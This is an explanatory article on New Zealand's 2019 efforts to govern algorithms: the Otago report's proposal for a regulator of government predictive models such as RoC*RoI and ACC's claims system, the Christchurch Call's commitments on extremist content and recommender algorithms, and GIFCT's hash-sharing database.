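# New Zealand AI policy in 2019: the Otago report on government algorithms, the Christchurch Call and the World Economic Forum project

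## How was New Zealand using and overseeing algorithms by 2019?

New Zealand was involved in three separate attempts to govern algorithms in 2019. On 15 May the governments of New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments on terrorist and violent extremist content online, two months after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch. In the week of 27 May a University of Otago team, funded by the New Zealand Law Foundation, published a study of the state's own algorithms. *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues, 2019) proposed an independent regulator. From September officials were scoping a project on AI regulation with the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation best known for its meetings in Davos. The Department of Internal Affairs made the project public on 4 November in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)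 workshop to start national conversation* (2019), five days after about fifty guests had met in Wellington to discuss it.

### Predictive models and their errors

In these debates, "AI" mostly meant statistics. Gavaghan and colleagues doubted that any general definition of AI would tell a regulator what it covered, so they wrote about predictive models instead. A predictive model is a tool, built from past cases, that estimates an unknown fact about a person or thing from known facts. In their example, a line fitted to the heights and weights of a sample of people (the "training set") gives a likely weight for anyone whose height is known. The unknown fact doesn't have to be in the future; a model can also estimate whether last year's tax return was honest. This definition covers both an eighteenth-century insurer's mortality table, which is a simple predictive model, and a deep neural network.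 The newer methods handle more variables and messier relationships, but often nobody can follow how they reach an answer.

Such guesses can miss real cases or flag people wrongly. In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its model catches 80 of the frauds and misses 20, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest claims, which is 495 people.

| (invented numbers) | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
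|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 495 honest claimants under suspicion are false positives, and the 20 frauds the model misses are false negatives. Only 80 of the 575 flagged claims are fraudulent, about one in seven. Although the model catches four frauds in five and wrongly flags only one honest claim in twenty, honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so the false positives outnumber the frauds it catches. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a model that never flagged anybody would be right about 99% of the claims, compared with 94.85% for this one.

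Models like this usually produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which a claim gets flagged. In an example with numbers that are also invented, a lower threshold might catch 95 of the frauds and flag 1,485 honest people, while a higher one might catch 50 frauds and flag 99 honest people. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, reducing one kind of error increases the other, so choosing the threshold is partly a choice about who should bear the mistakes. Gavaghan and colleagues would lean towards false positives when picking people for a rehabilitation project, and towards false negatives when deciding whether someone is guilty of a crime.

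A recommender algorithm, the software that chooses and orders what each user of an online platform sees, relies on similar techniques. It is trained on records of what people watched, clicked or skipped, and it predicts, for example, whether a particular user will watch a particular video. The platform then puts the items with the best scores at the top. Gavaghan and colleagues stressed that Google, Amazon and Facebook were using basically the same kinds of model as government departments, so the word "algorithm" came to cover both a prisoner's risk score and a social media feed. They thought regulating the big platforms was more urgent but would need slow international agreements. They began with government use of algorithms because a small country could act on that by itself.

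Fraud models and recommenders share techniques but pose different problems. A fraud model does harm mainly through errors, while a recommender can do harm even when it correctly predicts that a user will want to watch a recording of a massacre.

### The 2018 stocktake

Until late 2018 outsiders knew little about which algorithms New Zealand's agencies were running. Journalists and academics had criticised individual tools at Immigration New Zealand and at the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state accident insurer, but there was no list. In May 2018 the Department of Internal Affairs and Stats NZ's *Review of Government Algorithms* proposed a survey to ministers "as a first step to increasing transparency". Fourteen agencies answered a standard set of questions that June and July. Stats NZ published the results on 25 October in its *Algorithm assessment report* (2018), which RNZ's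 *Algorithm stocktake* (2018) described that day as the first of its kind. Gavaghan and colleagues counted 32 algorithms across the 14 agencies, although the appendix lists tools at only 11 of them. Oranga Tamariki, the children's ministry, reported none.

The survey concentrated on "operational algorithms", which Stats NZ defined as analytical processes that produce or "materially inform" decisions with a significant impact on individuals or groups. It excluded algorithms for research and policy development, on the ground that they do not directly affect anyone, and "business rules", which are simple instructions such as a payroll calculation. Because the definition is based on a tool's effect and barely restricts its technique, the list includes very different tools. One plans school bus routes and makes no predictions about people, while another, used by police, estimates the probability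 that a family violence perpetrator will commit another crime against a family member within two years.

Some of the entries show how much a score could influence what happened to people, even when it didn't formally decide anything. Immigration New Zealand gave visa applications a risk rating that determined how closely an officer checked them before approving or declining them. The Ministry of Social Development used a model to rate school leavers' risk of long-term unemployment, based on facts that included truancy, whether anyone had ever notified the child protection agency about them, and whether their parents received a benefit. A provider called the 40% with the highest ratings to offer help. An error meant that a teenager either got an unneeded call or wasn't offered help they needed.

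Stats NZ's summary described every algorithm in the review as "embedded in policies that deliver clear public benefit", and stated that humans made almost all significant decisions. Its text is not quite consistent about human involvement. Stats NZ reported that no agency described making a significant negative decision without human oversight, but later described Inland Revenue automatically deducting money from people who owed obligations such as child support. Inland Revenue first gave them a chance to settle, and they had a right to discuss the deduction afterwards. Stats NZ treated the legislation allowing these deductions as the safeguard.

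Stats NZ found that few agencies reported regularly reviewing algorithms already in use, and only a minority had a formal way of considering a tool's limitations while developing it. Three-quarters of agencies described their algorithms online, but often in technical language on pages that were hard to find. None of the material agencies submitted mentioned consulting the people affected by the algorithms. Stats NZ recommended fixing all these problems and bringing a te ao Māori (Māori worldview) perspective into development, but it worded most of its recommendations as things agencies should give "consideration" to.

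The Otago researchers welcomed the survey but pointed to gaps in it. James Maclaurin, a co-author of their report, said in a University of Otago statement (2018) that a list is very different from an audit. The survey contained almost nothing on how accurate the tools were, how many false positives and false negatives they produced, or whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups. This seems the most serious criticism of it. Agencies reported on themselves, and the survey provides almost none of the figures needed to fill in a table like the one above. Maclaurin's colleague John Zerilli questioned the safeguard Stats NZ emphasised most, the "human in the loop", which requires a person to review or make a decision that a machine has informed. He saw a risk of false reassurance if people come to depend too much on the machine's recommendation.

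### A risk score for offenders

RoC*RoI was the oldest and most consequential of the predictive models on the list. The Department of Corrections developed it with the University of Canterbury in 1995 and put it into general use in 2001, according to Johnston's *Assessing risk of re-offending*. The name stands for risk of reconviction multiplied by risk of imprisonment. The department's *Risk of Reconviction* (1999) gives the example of someone with a 90% chance of reconviction but only a 10% chance of prison for the new offence, who scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or 9%. A persistent petty offender therefore scores as low risk, as the department intended, because it wanted to find people likely to offend seriously. The score covers five years, counted from release for prisoners and from the start of the sentence for people serving community sentences. A score below 0.3 is low risk, and 0.7 or more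 is high risk.

The model uses logistic regression. It gives a numerical weight to each of some 30 to 35 facts, including sex, age at first conviction, and the number, seriousness and spacing of past offences. It adds up the weighted values to get a total *z* and converts that into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Statisticians set the weights so that the probabilities fit what happened to past offenders as closely as possible.

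The scores helped determine who got into rehabilitation programmes, how closely probation officers supervised people, and what the Parole Board read before deciding on release. It is less clear whether sentencing judges saw them. Gavaghan and colleagues quote a 2009 Corrections document according to which pre-sentence reports include the scores, but Johnston, a Corrections research manager, wrote in February 2021 that judges do not receive them. Practice may have changed between those dates.

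The model's age was also a problem. Its weights came from people convicted in 1983, 1988 and 1993, and policing and sentencing had since changed. Johnston reports that it remained remarkably accurate for released prisoners but overestimated the risk for people on community sentences. Among 100 such people with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, it predicted that about 45 would be reconvicted and imprisoned within five years, but only about half that number were. Johnston thought this was unlikely to cause injustice because the worst outcome was an unnecessary rehabilitation programme. Corrections recalculated the weights using about 40,000 people's records from 2011 and was still introducing the new version in early 2021. Stats NZ's case study of RoC*RoI does not include any of this information.

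Staff also knew that the model underestimated some offenders' risk. Many men who offend sexually against children got very low scores because their offences tend to be years apart and often go undetected. Corrections normally classed them as high risk whatever their score, and this "professional override" is an example of useful human oversight.

Ethnicity is a harder issue because Māori are heavily over-represented in New Zealand's prisons. The tool originally used ethnicity as a variable. In 2003 Corrections found that it could reduce the weight on ethnicity to zero and adjust the other variables without losing accuracy, because they correlated so closely with ethnicity. The variable was therefore unnecessary, but removing it may have changed little, and Gavaghan and colleagues warned that the remaining variables might be acting as proxies. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims that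 the Crown has breached its 1840 treaty with Māori, examined the tool in 2005. It found that Corrections had not consulted Māori adequately, which was inconsistent with the treaty's principles, but that nobody had established that the tool harmed Māori.

### A claims system that could not say no

ACC pays for treatment and lost earnings after accidents. It was handling about two million claims a year by hand and accepting some 96% of them. In September 2018 it switched to a system that can accept a claim or refer it to staff, but cannot decline it.

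ACC (2018) described its claims system in unusual detail. A logistic regression model, built from 12 million past claims, estimates the probability that ACC would accept a claim. The diagnosis matters more than all the other factors combined, which include the delay in lodging the claim, the claimant's age, and how often ACC had accepted claims from the same clinic. The system accepts claims that score above a threshold. A claim just below it goes to a second model, which estimates complexity, and the system accepts the claim if it looks cheap and simple. Everything else goes to a person. One doubtful diagnosis is enough to refer a whole claim, so a person would review a claim for both an ankle sprain and alcohol poisoning. ACC considered neural networks and similar methods, which it expected to be slightly more accurate, but rejected them largely because staff could not have interpreted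 the results.

ACC also published the error figures that the government-wide survey lacked. In a test on claims from 2016, automatically accepting the safest tenth of eligible diagnoses produced 12,840 acceptances, of which ACC had later declined 2. Accepting 80% included 218 that were later declined, and accepting 90% included 409. Going from 80% to 90% therefore added 12,840 acceptances and 191 declines, a decline rate nearly a hundred times that of the safest tenth. Even at 90%, the system was right 99.65% of the time, although accepting every claim unread would have been right about 96% of the time. But ACC also found that many of the declines came from information that arrived later. It left gender and ethnicity out of the model and found only minor differences between groups in its tests.

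The design is fairly safe because wrongly accepting a claim only loses ACC money, and wrongly referring one only makes the claimant wait for a person to look at it, as everybody did before. The rule can't guarantee that staff judge a referred claim independently of the model. Claimants can at least see their own scores, according to ACC's *Explaining your claim information*, and in the current version of *How we assess claims*, ACC still promises that the system won't decline anyone. Colin Gavaghan, the Otago report's lead author, was open to automating simple, low-risk decisions of this kind. In RNZ's *Govt algorithm use growing, regulation needed* (2019), he reserved his call for closer scrutiny for decisions such as who stays in prison and who keeps their children.

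### The law and the watchdogs

No New Zealand law dealt specifically with algorithms in early 2019, but several general laws applied. The Privacy Act 1993, overseen by the Privacy Commissioner, limited what agencies could do with personal information and required them to take reasonable steps to check it before use. The Human Rights Act 1993 prohibited public bodies from discriminating, directly or indirectly, on grounds such as race, sex and age, and the Human Rights Commission worked on those issues. Under the Official Information Act 1982, people could demand written reasons for a government decision about them, whether or not a computer was involved, but they had no comparable right against private companies.

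These protections had limits in practice. Gavaghan and colleagues describe a 2010 complaint about a debt collector that passed records to a credit reporter by a fully automated process. The Privacy Commissioner found a breach of the accuracy principle and held that a person had to add a manual note to the record. But the complainant could not show that the breach had caused harm, which the Act generally required for a breach to count as an interference with privacy.

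In addition to the general law, New Zealand had six principles for the safe use of data, issued in May 2018 by the Privacy Commissioner and the Government Chief Data Steward, who is the head of Stats NZ. The principles were sensible but unenforceable. The country had no AI regulator and no national AI strategy, although a New Zealand media release of 2 May 2018, listed on Stats NZ's *Algorithm assessment report* page, had promised to "move quickly on AI action plan". By Gavaghan and colleagues' count, 26 governments had produced a strategy or a national assessment by the end of that year. The standing commitment on algorithms was a milestone in Open Government Partnership New Zealand's *National Action Plan 2018-2020*, under which officials and civil society would "consider next steps" for assurance across government.

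## What regulator did the Otago report propose, and why?

While officials considered next steps, University of Otago researchers Colin Gavaghan, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin, John Zerilli and Joy Liddicoat set out their own proposal in *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*. The report was the first phase of a project on AI and law, and the second phase would cover employment. The New Zealand Law Foundation committed up to $432,217 to the project. In the Foundation's *New Research finds Government AI use needs Guidelines and Regulator* (2019), its director, Lynda Hagen, said the research was urgent because few people in the country understood AI and its effects. The researchers also expected experience with government algorithms to help later with the harder job of regulating the technology giants.

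The Otago report argues for a regulator largely by going through the protections New Zealand already had, or might add, and finding that none of them was enough.

### Why the existing protections fell short

No independent body was checking how often government models were wrong, so Gavaghan and colleagues wanted independent, public oversight of accuracy. They did not expect the figures to be impressive. Data scientists often summarise a model's performance with its AUC. For a reoffending model, this is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. People in many fields accept 0.7, which means the model ranks about three such pairs in ten the wrong way round. Gavaghan and colleagues opposed a single AUC threshold for the whole government, because a tolerable error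 in one setting may be intolerable in another. They also opposed lighter scrutiny for tools that only offer help, since a poor model will miss many of the people who need that help.

The usual reassurance about government algorithms was that a human would stay in the loop. In a release from the University of Otago (2019), Gavaghan warned that this could become a "regulatory placebo", a measure that makes people feel protected without making them safer. One reason is automation bias, in which people trust a machine's output more than they should, sometimes over the evidence of their own senses. Another is complacency, in which operators assume that a system is reliable and stop watching it. In the research that Gavaghan and colleagues reviewed, both problems affected experts as much as novices, and training did little to correct them.

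The problem gets worse as the tool improves, because people relax around a system that is usually right and are likely to miss its mistakes. The authors thought this stopped mattering only when a tool was substantially better than a person at the task. For such tools, they favoured giving the machine and the person separate jobs, so that nobody has to supervise the machine's part. They thought ACC's claims system, which accepts simple claims and leaves the rest to staff, came close to this arrangement.

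Whether involving a person improves a decision seems to depend on the task. In a 2007 case about supervising a released offender, the Court of Appeal observed that an accident leaving him tetraplegic would presumably cancel whatever his risk scores implied. A model without that information couldn't take account of it. But in another case that year, the same court found a mistake in a risk test scored by hand and told Corrections to present only electronic scores in future. The Otago report didn't conclude that people should stay out of decisions. It suggested that officials form their own view before looking at the score, but acknowledged that nobody had shown that this works.

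Over-reliance on an algorithm can also be unlawful. When Parliament gives a decision to a particular minister or official, that person has to make it. They may take advice, including from a computer, but they may not hand the decision over without authority, or "fetter" their discretion by following a policy blindly. Signing off on somebody else's answer without considering it doesn't count as making the decision. An official who has become complacent could therefore break the law without meaning to.

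The High Court held in 2003 that the reasons people can demand under section 23 of the Official Information Act must let both a reviewing body and the people with a stake in the decision follow the thinking behind it. In a 2018 Privacy Act case, a doctor who had applied for specialist training received a sheet of coded marks, and the tribunal ordered the college to supply the key. The case suggests that a risk score alone would probably not satisfy section 23.

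Gavaghan and colleagues did not think this ruled out complex models. Judges and officials can't describe what happens in their brains when they decide, so it would be odd to demand the equivalent from a machine. People mostly want to know which factors counted and how much. For a neural network, engineers can train a second, simpler model to imitate the first one around the case in question, although the simpler model can misrepresent the original. None of this helps if the vendor keeps the workings secret. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged a sentence informed by COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker treated the weights as a trade secret, and Loomis lost. Gavaghan and colleagues therefore wanted agencies to build their tools in-house or buy them on terms that allow publication.

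COMPAS also shows why "make it fair" is not a usable instruction. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended, so the score meant much the same for both groups. Yet among defendants who did *not* reoffend, COMPAS had rated 42% of the black defendants and 22% of the white ones as medium or high risk. Each side in the dispute had a reasonable definition of fairness, and a tool generally can't satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates. An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows the conflict:

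| (invented numbers) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 500 | 800 |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

A high rating means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are three times as likely to get one if they are in group A. Making that likelihood equal would mean giving the ratings different meanings in the two groups. The authors left the definition of fairness open and wanted each agency to consider which kind suited its use.

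As with RoC*RoI, leaving ethnicity out doesn't rule out discrimination, because other facts can act as proxies for it. If past policing was discriminatory, using criminal records carries that discrimination into the algorithm's results. To find this indirect discrimination, somebody has to compare results across whole groups.

The Otago report argued that individuals were badly placed to hold agencies to account for their algorithms. Many people don't know that an agency has scored them, and those who do often lack the time, money or expertise to object. Even a successful complainant learns only about one case. A parent who believes a child protection score is wrong can't see whether the model makes that mistake twice as often for Māori families. The report supported keeping and strengthening individual rights, but concluded that somebody also had to check how the algorithms performed across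 all cases.

### The eight steps

The process they sketched starts inside the agency. The Ministry of Social Development had developed PHRaE, the Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics framework, with Tim Dare of Auckland University. It is an interactive questionnaire for teams planning a new use of personal data. It asks who would benefit and who might suffer, whether the ministry needs the information and collected it for this purpose, whether the information is accurate, and whether the plan would discriminate. Gavaghan and colleagues liked it because a team can remove a problem cheaply at the design stage. But PHRaE was new, nobody outside had reviewed its results, and the public couldn't see the standards it applied. They wanted it to feed into outside oversight, as follows:

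1. An agency that wants to build or buy a tool, or to put an old one to a new use, takes the plan through a framework like PHRaE.
2. It writes a report covering accuracy, privacy, human rights and transparency.
3. If its internal reviewers are not satisfied, it revises the plan and resubmits it.
4. Once they are satisfied, it sends the regulator a report that includes an accuracy rating.
5. If the regulator sees no new risks, or thinks the agency is managing them adequately, the agency can go ahead.
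6. If not, the regulator can demand more information, impose conditions or, presumably rarely, refuse permission.
7. The regulator keeps a register of uses, and agencies reassess their tools and report back every year or every three years.
8. The regulator publishes an annual report listing each algorithm's inputs and outputs, except where that would help people game it.

The agencies do most of the work, which makes the scheme cheaper but also makes the regulator depend heavily on what they write. Step 7 matters because some harms appear only once a model is in use. A design team can guess beforehand that a model might worsen an existing inequality, but it can't measure the effect.

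### A paper form and the boot camps

The Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool (YORST) is a useful test of this process. New Zealand Police introduced it in 2007 to help manage young people at risk of reoffending. It is a checkbox form about the young person's friends and family, including family violence and living situation, and the answers are added up to give a score. An external review in 2010 found that its factors were reliable indicators of reoffending. Gavaghan and colleagues thought the tool was well suited to its purpose.

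In August 2017 the governing National Party proposed another use for YORST. It promised a "Young Serious Offender" category for about 150 young people, 50 of whom would go to an army-run camp at Waiouru each year, according to RNZ's *PM pledges to send young criminals to military camp* (2017). The Equal Justice Project's *POLITICS WEEK* (2017), a critical post on a student group's blog, lists the criteria. A young person would need to have committed an offence with a maximum sentence of at least fourteen years, scored 70 or more on YORST, and seriously offended again after time in custody. Judges could add others who posed a significant risk. Anyone in the category would lose the chance of early release from a youth facility, and those aged 14 or over who committed another serious offence would go automatically to an adult court.

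The form would have stayed the same, but a mistaken score would have done far more harm. A false positive in case management might bring a teenager some unneeded attention, while under the new policy it could help put them in an adult court. Critics also objected that using the form this way would punish young people for what their families and friends had done. The form has no question about ethnicity, but Māori children are more likely to live in poor neighbourhoods and in families that somebody has reported to the child protection agency, so the camps would probably have held a disproportionate number of them.

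Under the eight steps, this new use would have sent police back to step 1. The accuracy report would have had to show how many young people with 70 points go on to offend seriously, as well as evidence that the form's factors predict reoffending. The regulator could have asked for figures by ethnicity, required the police to leave out the family questions, or refused to allow the use. It might also have asked whether the camps worked, since even a perfect score doesn't help much if the programme fails the people sent to it. In Newsroom's *boot camps wont sell politics to young people* (2017), Max Harris recalled that the youth justice group JustSpeak had found little evidence for boot camps six years earlier. The Equal Justice Project cited a government study in which 86% of graduates from an earlier military-style programme reoffended within a year.

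One difficulty is that National was proposing a change in the law, and a regulator can't veto an Act of Parliament. Another is that Gavaghan and colleagues themselves doubted whether compulsory reassessment of every new use was politically viable. National lost power after the 2017 election, so nobody tested the point, but the idea of a young serious offender category returned in Oranga Tamariki's *Young serious offender declaration and military-style academies* (2024), an official analysis of legislation to create one.

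The other difficulty is scope. As far as the authors knew, people had devised YORST by hand rather than training it on data, and they add up the score by hand too. A law about "AI" or trained models would not cover it. The authors recognised this and argued that scrutiny should depend on how a tool is used and the harm it could do. But they formally recommended a regulator of "predictive algorithms", which by their own definition learn from data. Taken literally, that would leave YORST off the register, and it could give an agency a reason to keep a risky tool on paper.

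### How firm was the proposal?

The authors worded their central recommendation more strongly in the executive summary, where they wrote that they "have proposed the creation of an independent regulatory agency", than in the recommendations at the end, where they wrote that the government "should consider" establishing one. They offered no detailed proposal for its form. They preferred a "relatively 'hard-edged'" body that could demand answers and refuse permission, but thought that even a light-touch one, issuing guidance and advice, would be useful. The regulator didn't have to be a new organisation. Parliament had already allowed for an existing one to handle complaints about harmful online content, and the role went to Netsafe, an online safety non-profit.

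Some of the publicity made the proposal sound more settled than it was. The University of Otago announced that the report "recommends" a regulator. The New Zealand Law Society's headline, *Regulation of government AI algorithms needed, says report*, was just as definite, although the article accurately quoted the preference for a hard-edged body. Global Government Forum's *New report calls for New Zealand AI watchdog* (2019) included both the proposal and the authors' admission that the regulator's form was still open. The report argued strongly for a regulator and sketched how it might work, but left its legal form and budget to others.

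The Otago report examined two New Zealand models for a stricter regulator. One was the Medicines Act 1981, under which a company needs the health minister's consent to sell a medicine, and officials first assess its safety, quality and efficacy. The company must report serious side effects afterwards, and the authorities can withdraw the product. The American lawyer Andrew Tutt had suggested similar approvals for the most dangerous algorithms, each limited to a stated use, with penalties for using one "off-label". Using YORST in the boot camps would have been off-label.

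The Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 adds a screening step. Officials classify a substance by properties such as flammability and toxicity, and only substances that reach minimum levels need approval, which may come with conditions. Gavaghan and colleagues saw some merit in this version because it would spare low-risk tools. They accepted that licensing algorithms like poisons might look excessive, but replied that decisions about imprisonment or taking children from their families can do very serious harm. An algorithm's danger is harder to measure than a substance's, because a laboratory can test whether a liquid burns, but the danger of a risk score depends on who uses it and for what.

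### Objections and reactions

The legal scholar Chris Reed had argued in 2018 that it was too early for an AI regulator, because a regulator needs principles for reducing risks and nobody can write those until the risks are known. The Otago team doubted that a complete list of risks was necessary. They added that even if Reed's objection held for AI in general, it hardly applied to government prediction, where the risks of error, bias and over-reliance were already familiar. Their reply seems right, at least for tools like RoC*RoI that had been in use for decades.

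A House of Lords committee had raised a harder objection in the same year: existing regulators know their own sectors best. In New Zealand that would mean at least the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission. Gavaghan and colleagues gave three reasons for doubting that this would work:

- **Diffuseness:** an agency would have to deal with several bodies about one algorithm.
- **Capacity:** the work could overload existing regulators, as the Lords committee itself had recognised.
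- **Expertise:** it was not clear that any of them could test a model for accuracy or bias.

Expertise looks like the best of these reasons for a new regulator. More money would solve the capacity problem for an existing body as well as for a new one. The privacy and human rights bodies would also remain, so an agency might have one more office to consult. The report partly conceded this by allowing that an existing organisation could take on the role.

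David Parry, head of computer science at Auckland University of Technology, was one of the outside experts who commented on the report's release in the Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the report understated the risks. He said that these systems can be judged only through open, well-designed trials, not by inspecting them and checking them against a set of rules. His regulator would act like a medicines agency, requiring independent studies of whether an algorithm works, monitoring its outcomes, and stopping it if necessary. This goes further than the eight steps, in which the agency that wants the tool also supplies the main evidence for it.

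Amy Fletcher, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, welcomed the report and wanted algorithmic literacy taught from primary school. Benjamin Liu, a commercial law lecturer at the University of Auckland, put more weight on the benefits, citing police in New Delhi who had used facial recognition to recover 3,000 missing children in four days. Liu favoured making new rules as the need arose.

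Stats NZ's survey had found almost no sign that agencies consulted Māori about algorithms, and Gavaghan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not surveyed Māori opinion either. They had based their chapter on the dangers largely on published research and conversations with overseas experts. They called for consultation with Māori, Pacific people and poorer New Zealanders before the tools spread further, and said that a regulator would need a member who could speak from Māori experience. Parry agreed that the regulator would benefit from Māori thinking about collective rights, and thought those ideas applied to everyone. The Otago team suggested that the Ministry of Social Development, whose policies affect Māori disproportionately, could start by bringing Māori data scientists into its PHRaE assessments.

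## What did the Christchurch Call ask of platforms and their algorithms, and what followed?

An international agreement of sorts on the big platforms came before the Otago report did, although the Otago researchers had expected such agreements to be slow. It was a response to the attack of 15 March 2019, when a gunman murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Other people copied the footage and for 24 hours uploaded it to YouTube as often as once a second, according to GZERO Media's *Jacinda Ardern on the Christchurch Call*.

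Two months later, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered leaders and technology companies in Paris, according to the foreign ministry's *Christchurch Call to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online adopted*. Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight companies supported the Call at its launch. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies, 17 govts support Christchurch Call* lists the companies as Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube, counting YouTube separately from its owner, Google.

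### What the supporters promised

The Christchurch Call is a three-page text containing 25 voluntary commitments. Five are for governments, seven are for online companies, and thirteen are for both together.

Governments promised to work on the causes of extremism through education and by reducing inequality, to enforce their existing laws, and to encourage news media not to amplify terrorist material. They agreed only to "consider appropriate action" on new rules for platforms, with regulation as one possibility. The companies promised more: they would try to prevent people from uploading terrorist and violent extremist content, remove it immediately and permanently, reduce the risk from livestreaming, offer appeals, and report regularly on how much they removed. The joint commitments cover research, help for smaller platforms, a shared response to crises, and human rights.

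The companies made the commitment on algorithms, agreeing to review algorithms and other processes that "may drive users towards and/or amplify" this content, to look for points where they could intervene, and to make changes "where this occurs". A company might steer users away from the material or promote credible alternatives. It might also set up a way of reporting, designed with governments and civil society, that did not compromise trade secrets or weaken its methods through "unnecessary disclosure".

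Companies promised to review their algorithms and make changes where needed, but the Call says only that this work "may include" reporting. A company could therefore keep its promise without changing or publishing anything if its review concluded that its recommender algorithm drives nobody towards extremism.

The Call does not define terrorist and violent extremist content, set a penalty for breaking a commitment, or provide for an independent auditor. The Otago team wanted a regulator that could demand evidence and refuse permission, but the Call gave nobody either power. Its loose wording probably helped so many governments and companies agree within two months, but it left outsiders with little to measure. The Conversation's *The Christchurch Call is just a start* argued in 2019 that the companies had promised more openness about their content rules but not about their algorithms or business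 models, and that they were unlikely to open their recommenders to scrutiny.

### Objections, and a seat for civil society

Some critics thought the Call went too far. In *Our Statement on the Christchurch Process* (2019), published the day before the summit, the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech in the United States objected to "aggressive new forms of prior restraint on speech", meaning measures that block speech before it is published. The group wanted governments to go after violent people and organisations, and saw no reason to believe that restraining speech would prevent the next attack. It also disliked that governments led the process and could use it to pressure private companies.

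The Indian research group CIS noted that civil society had been left out of the drafting, and wanted it to have a say in any later definition of the content the Call covers. The organisers held a civil society meeting in Paris before the launch. But in *Reporting back*, Carter, the head of the non-profit InternetNZ, places that meeting after officials had put the Call together, which tends to support the complaint.

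To protect free expression, the Call's text requires supporters to act consistently with human rights and a "free, open and secure internet", and requires companies to offer an appeal even to someone whose upload they refused. The appeal is a real safeguard, but it comes after the refusal, and preventing uploads is still prior restraint.

Civil society groups later got a formal role through the Christchurch Call Advisory Network. The network's first independent evaluation, *Christchurch Call evaluation report* (2023), examined a selected sample of governments and companies. Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project left the network that same month and explained why in *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2023).

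Its founder, Milton Mueller, said in Newstalk ZB's *'We weren't encouraged to criticise'* (2024) that India was not honouring its commitments. *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports* (Crump, 2024) reported the wider allegation stated in its title. These claims come from one departing member, and the network did publish an evaluation. But a voluntary scheme depends on keeping its supporters, so pressure not to criticise them is at least plausible.

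Most supporters stayed, and more joined. The United States refused to join under President Trump, citing free speech, but joined in 2021 under President Biden, according to Just Security's *On Christchurch Call Anniversary, a Step Closer to Eradicating Terrorism Online*. OpenAI and Anthropic joined at a Paris summit in November 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). By May 2024, 56 governments and 19 online companies supported the Call, according to Scoop's *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*.

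Critics on two sides objected to the word "eliminate" in the Call's full title. A platform that tries to miss nothing has to remove doubtful cases, so it removes more legitimate content by mistake, just as a benefits agency wrongly flags more people when it lowers its threshold for suspecting fraud. ORF's *One Year Since the Christchurch Call to Action* (2020), from an Indian think tank, pointed out that automated filters concentrated on ISIS and Al-Qaeda, and therefore on Muslims and people from the Middle East. The filters had removed Arabic-language documentation of human rights abuses in Syria.

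In NE Global's *Countering online extremism online*, campaigners complained that the platforms were removing too little extremist content. Researchers had found the full Christchurch video on a library download site, and footage of a 2022 attack in Buffalo, New York, had spread on Facebook, Twitter and other platforms.

### Finding copies of a known file

The Call encourages companies to share databases of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. The main database belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) explains how it works. When a member company finds a terrorist video, it computes a hash, from which the video can't be reconstructed, and adds the hash to the database without sharing any user data. When someone uploads a file to another member's platform,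 that platform computes the file's hash and looks for a match. If it finds one, it decides what to do under its own rules.

An ordinary hash catches only identical files, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Platforms also use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the image changes slightly. In one simple version, software shrinks an image to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. It records a 1 wherever a square is brighter than its right-hand neighbour and a 0 otherwise, which gives eight digits per row and 64 in all. To compare two images, it counts the digits that differ.

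Suppose a platform treats two hashes as a match if they differ in ten or fewer digits (the numbers are invented). It would catch a compressed copy whose hash differs in three digits. If somebody cropped, mirrored or filmed the original off a screen, the new copy's hash might differ in 25, and the platform would miss it until a person found it and added its hash. Raising the limit to 25 would catch that copy but would also start to flag unrelated pictures, since two random 64-digit hashes differ in only 32 places on average. Hashes can't help with a broadcast while it is live, because there is no known file to match.

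At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes for some 408,000 distinct items. Of these hashes, 90,772 carried the label for the Christchurch attack.

GIFCT also had to decide which files belong in the database, which the Call leaves open. It originally accepted only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list covering Al-Qaida and ISIL, which would have excluded the Christchurch footage. In 2019 it added material from attackers who record or livestream their violence, and after a 2021 review it added manifestos and branded propaganda. The Lowy Institute's *Can violent extremist content online be eliminated?* notes that GIFCT's remit now covers violent extremism in general.

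GIFCT now also labels hashes by type of behaviour, and about three-quarters of the hashes with such a label are for glorifying terrorist acts, which is harder to judge than, say, bomb-making instructions. Only GIFCT and members that have signed an agreement can see the database. Members had left feedback on about 2% of the hashes, most of it favourable, but this is a weak check on wrongful entries.

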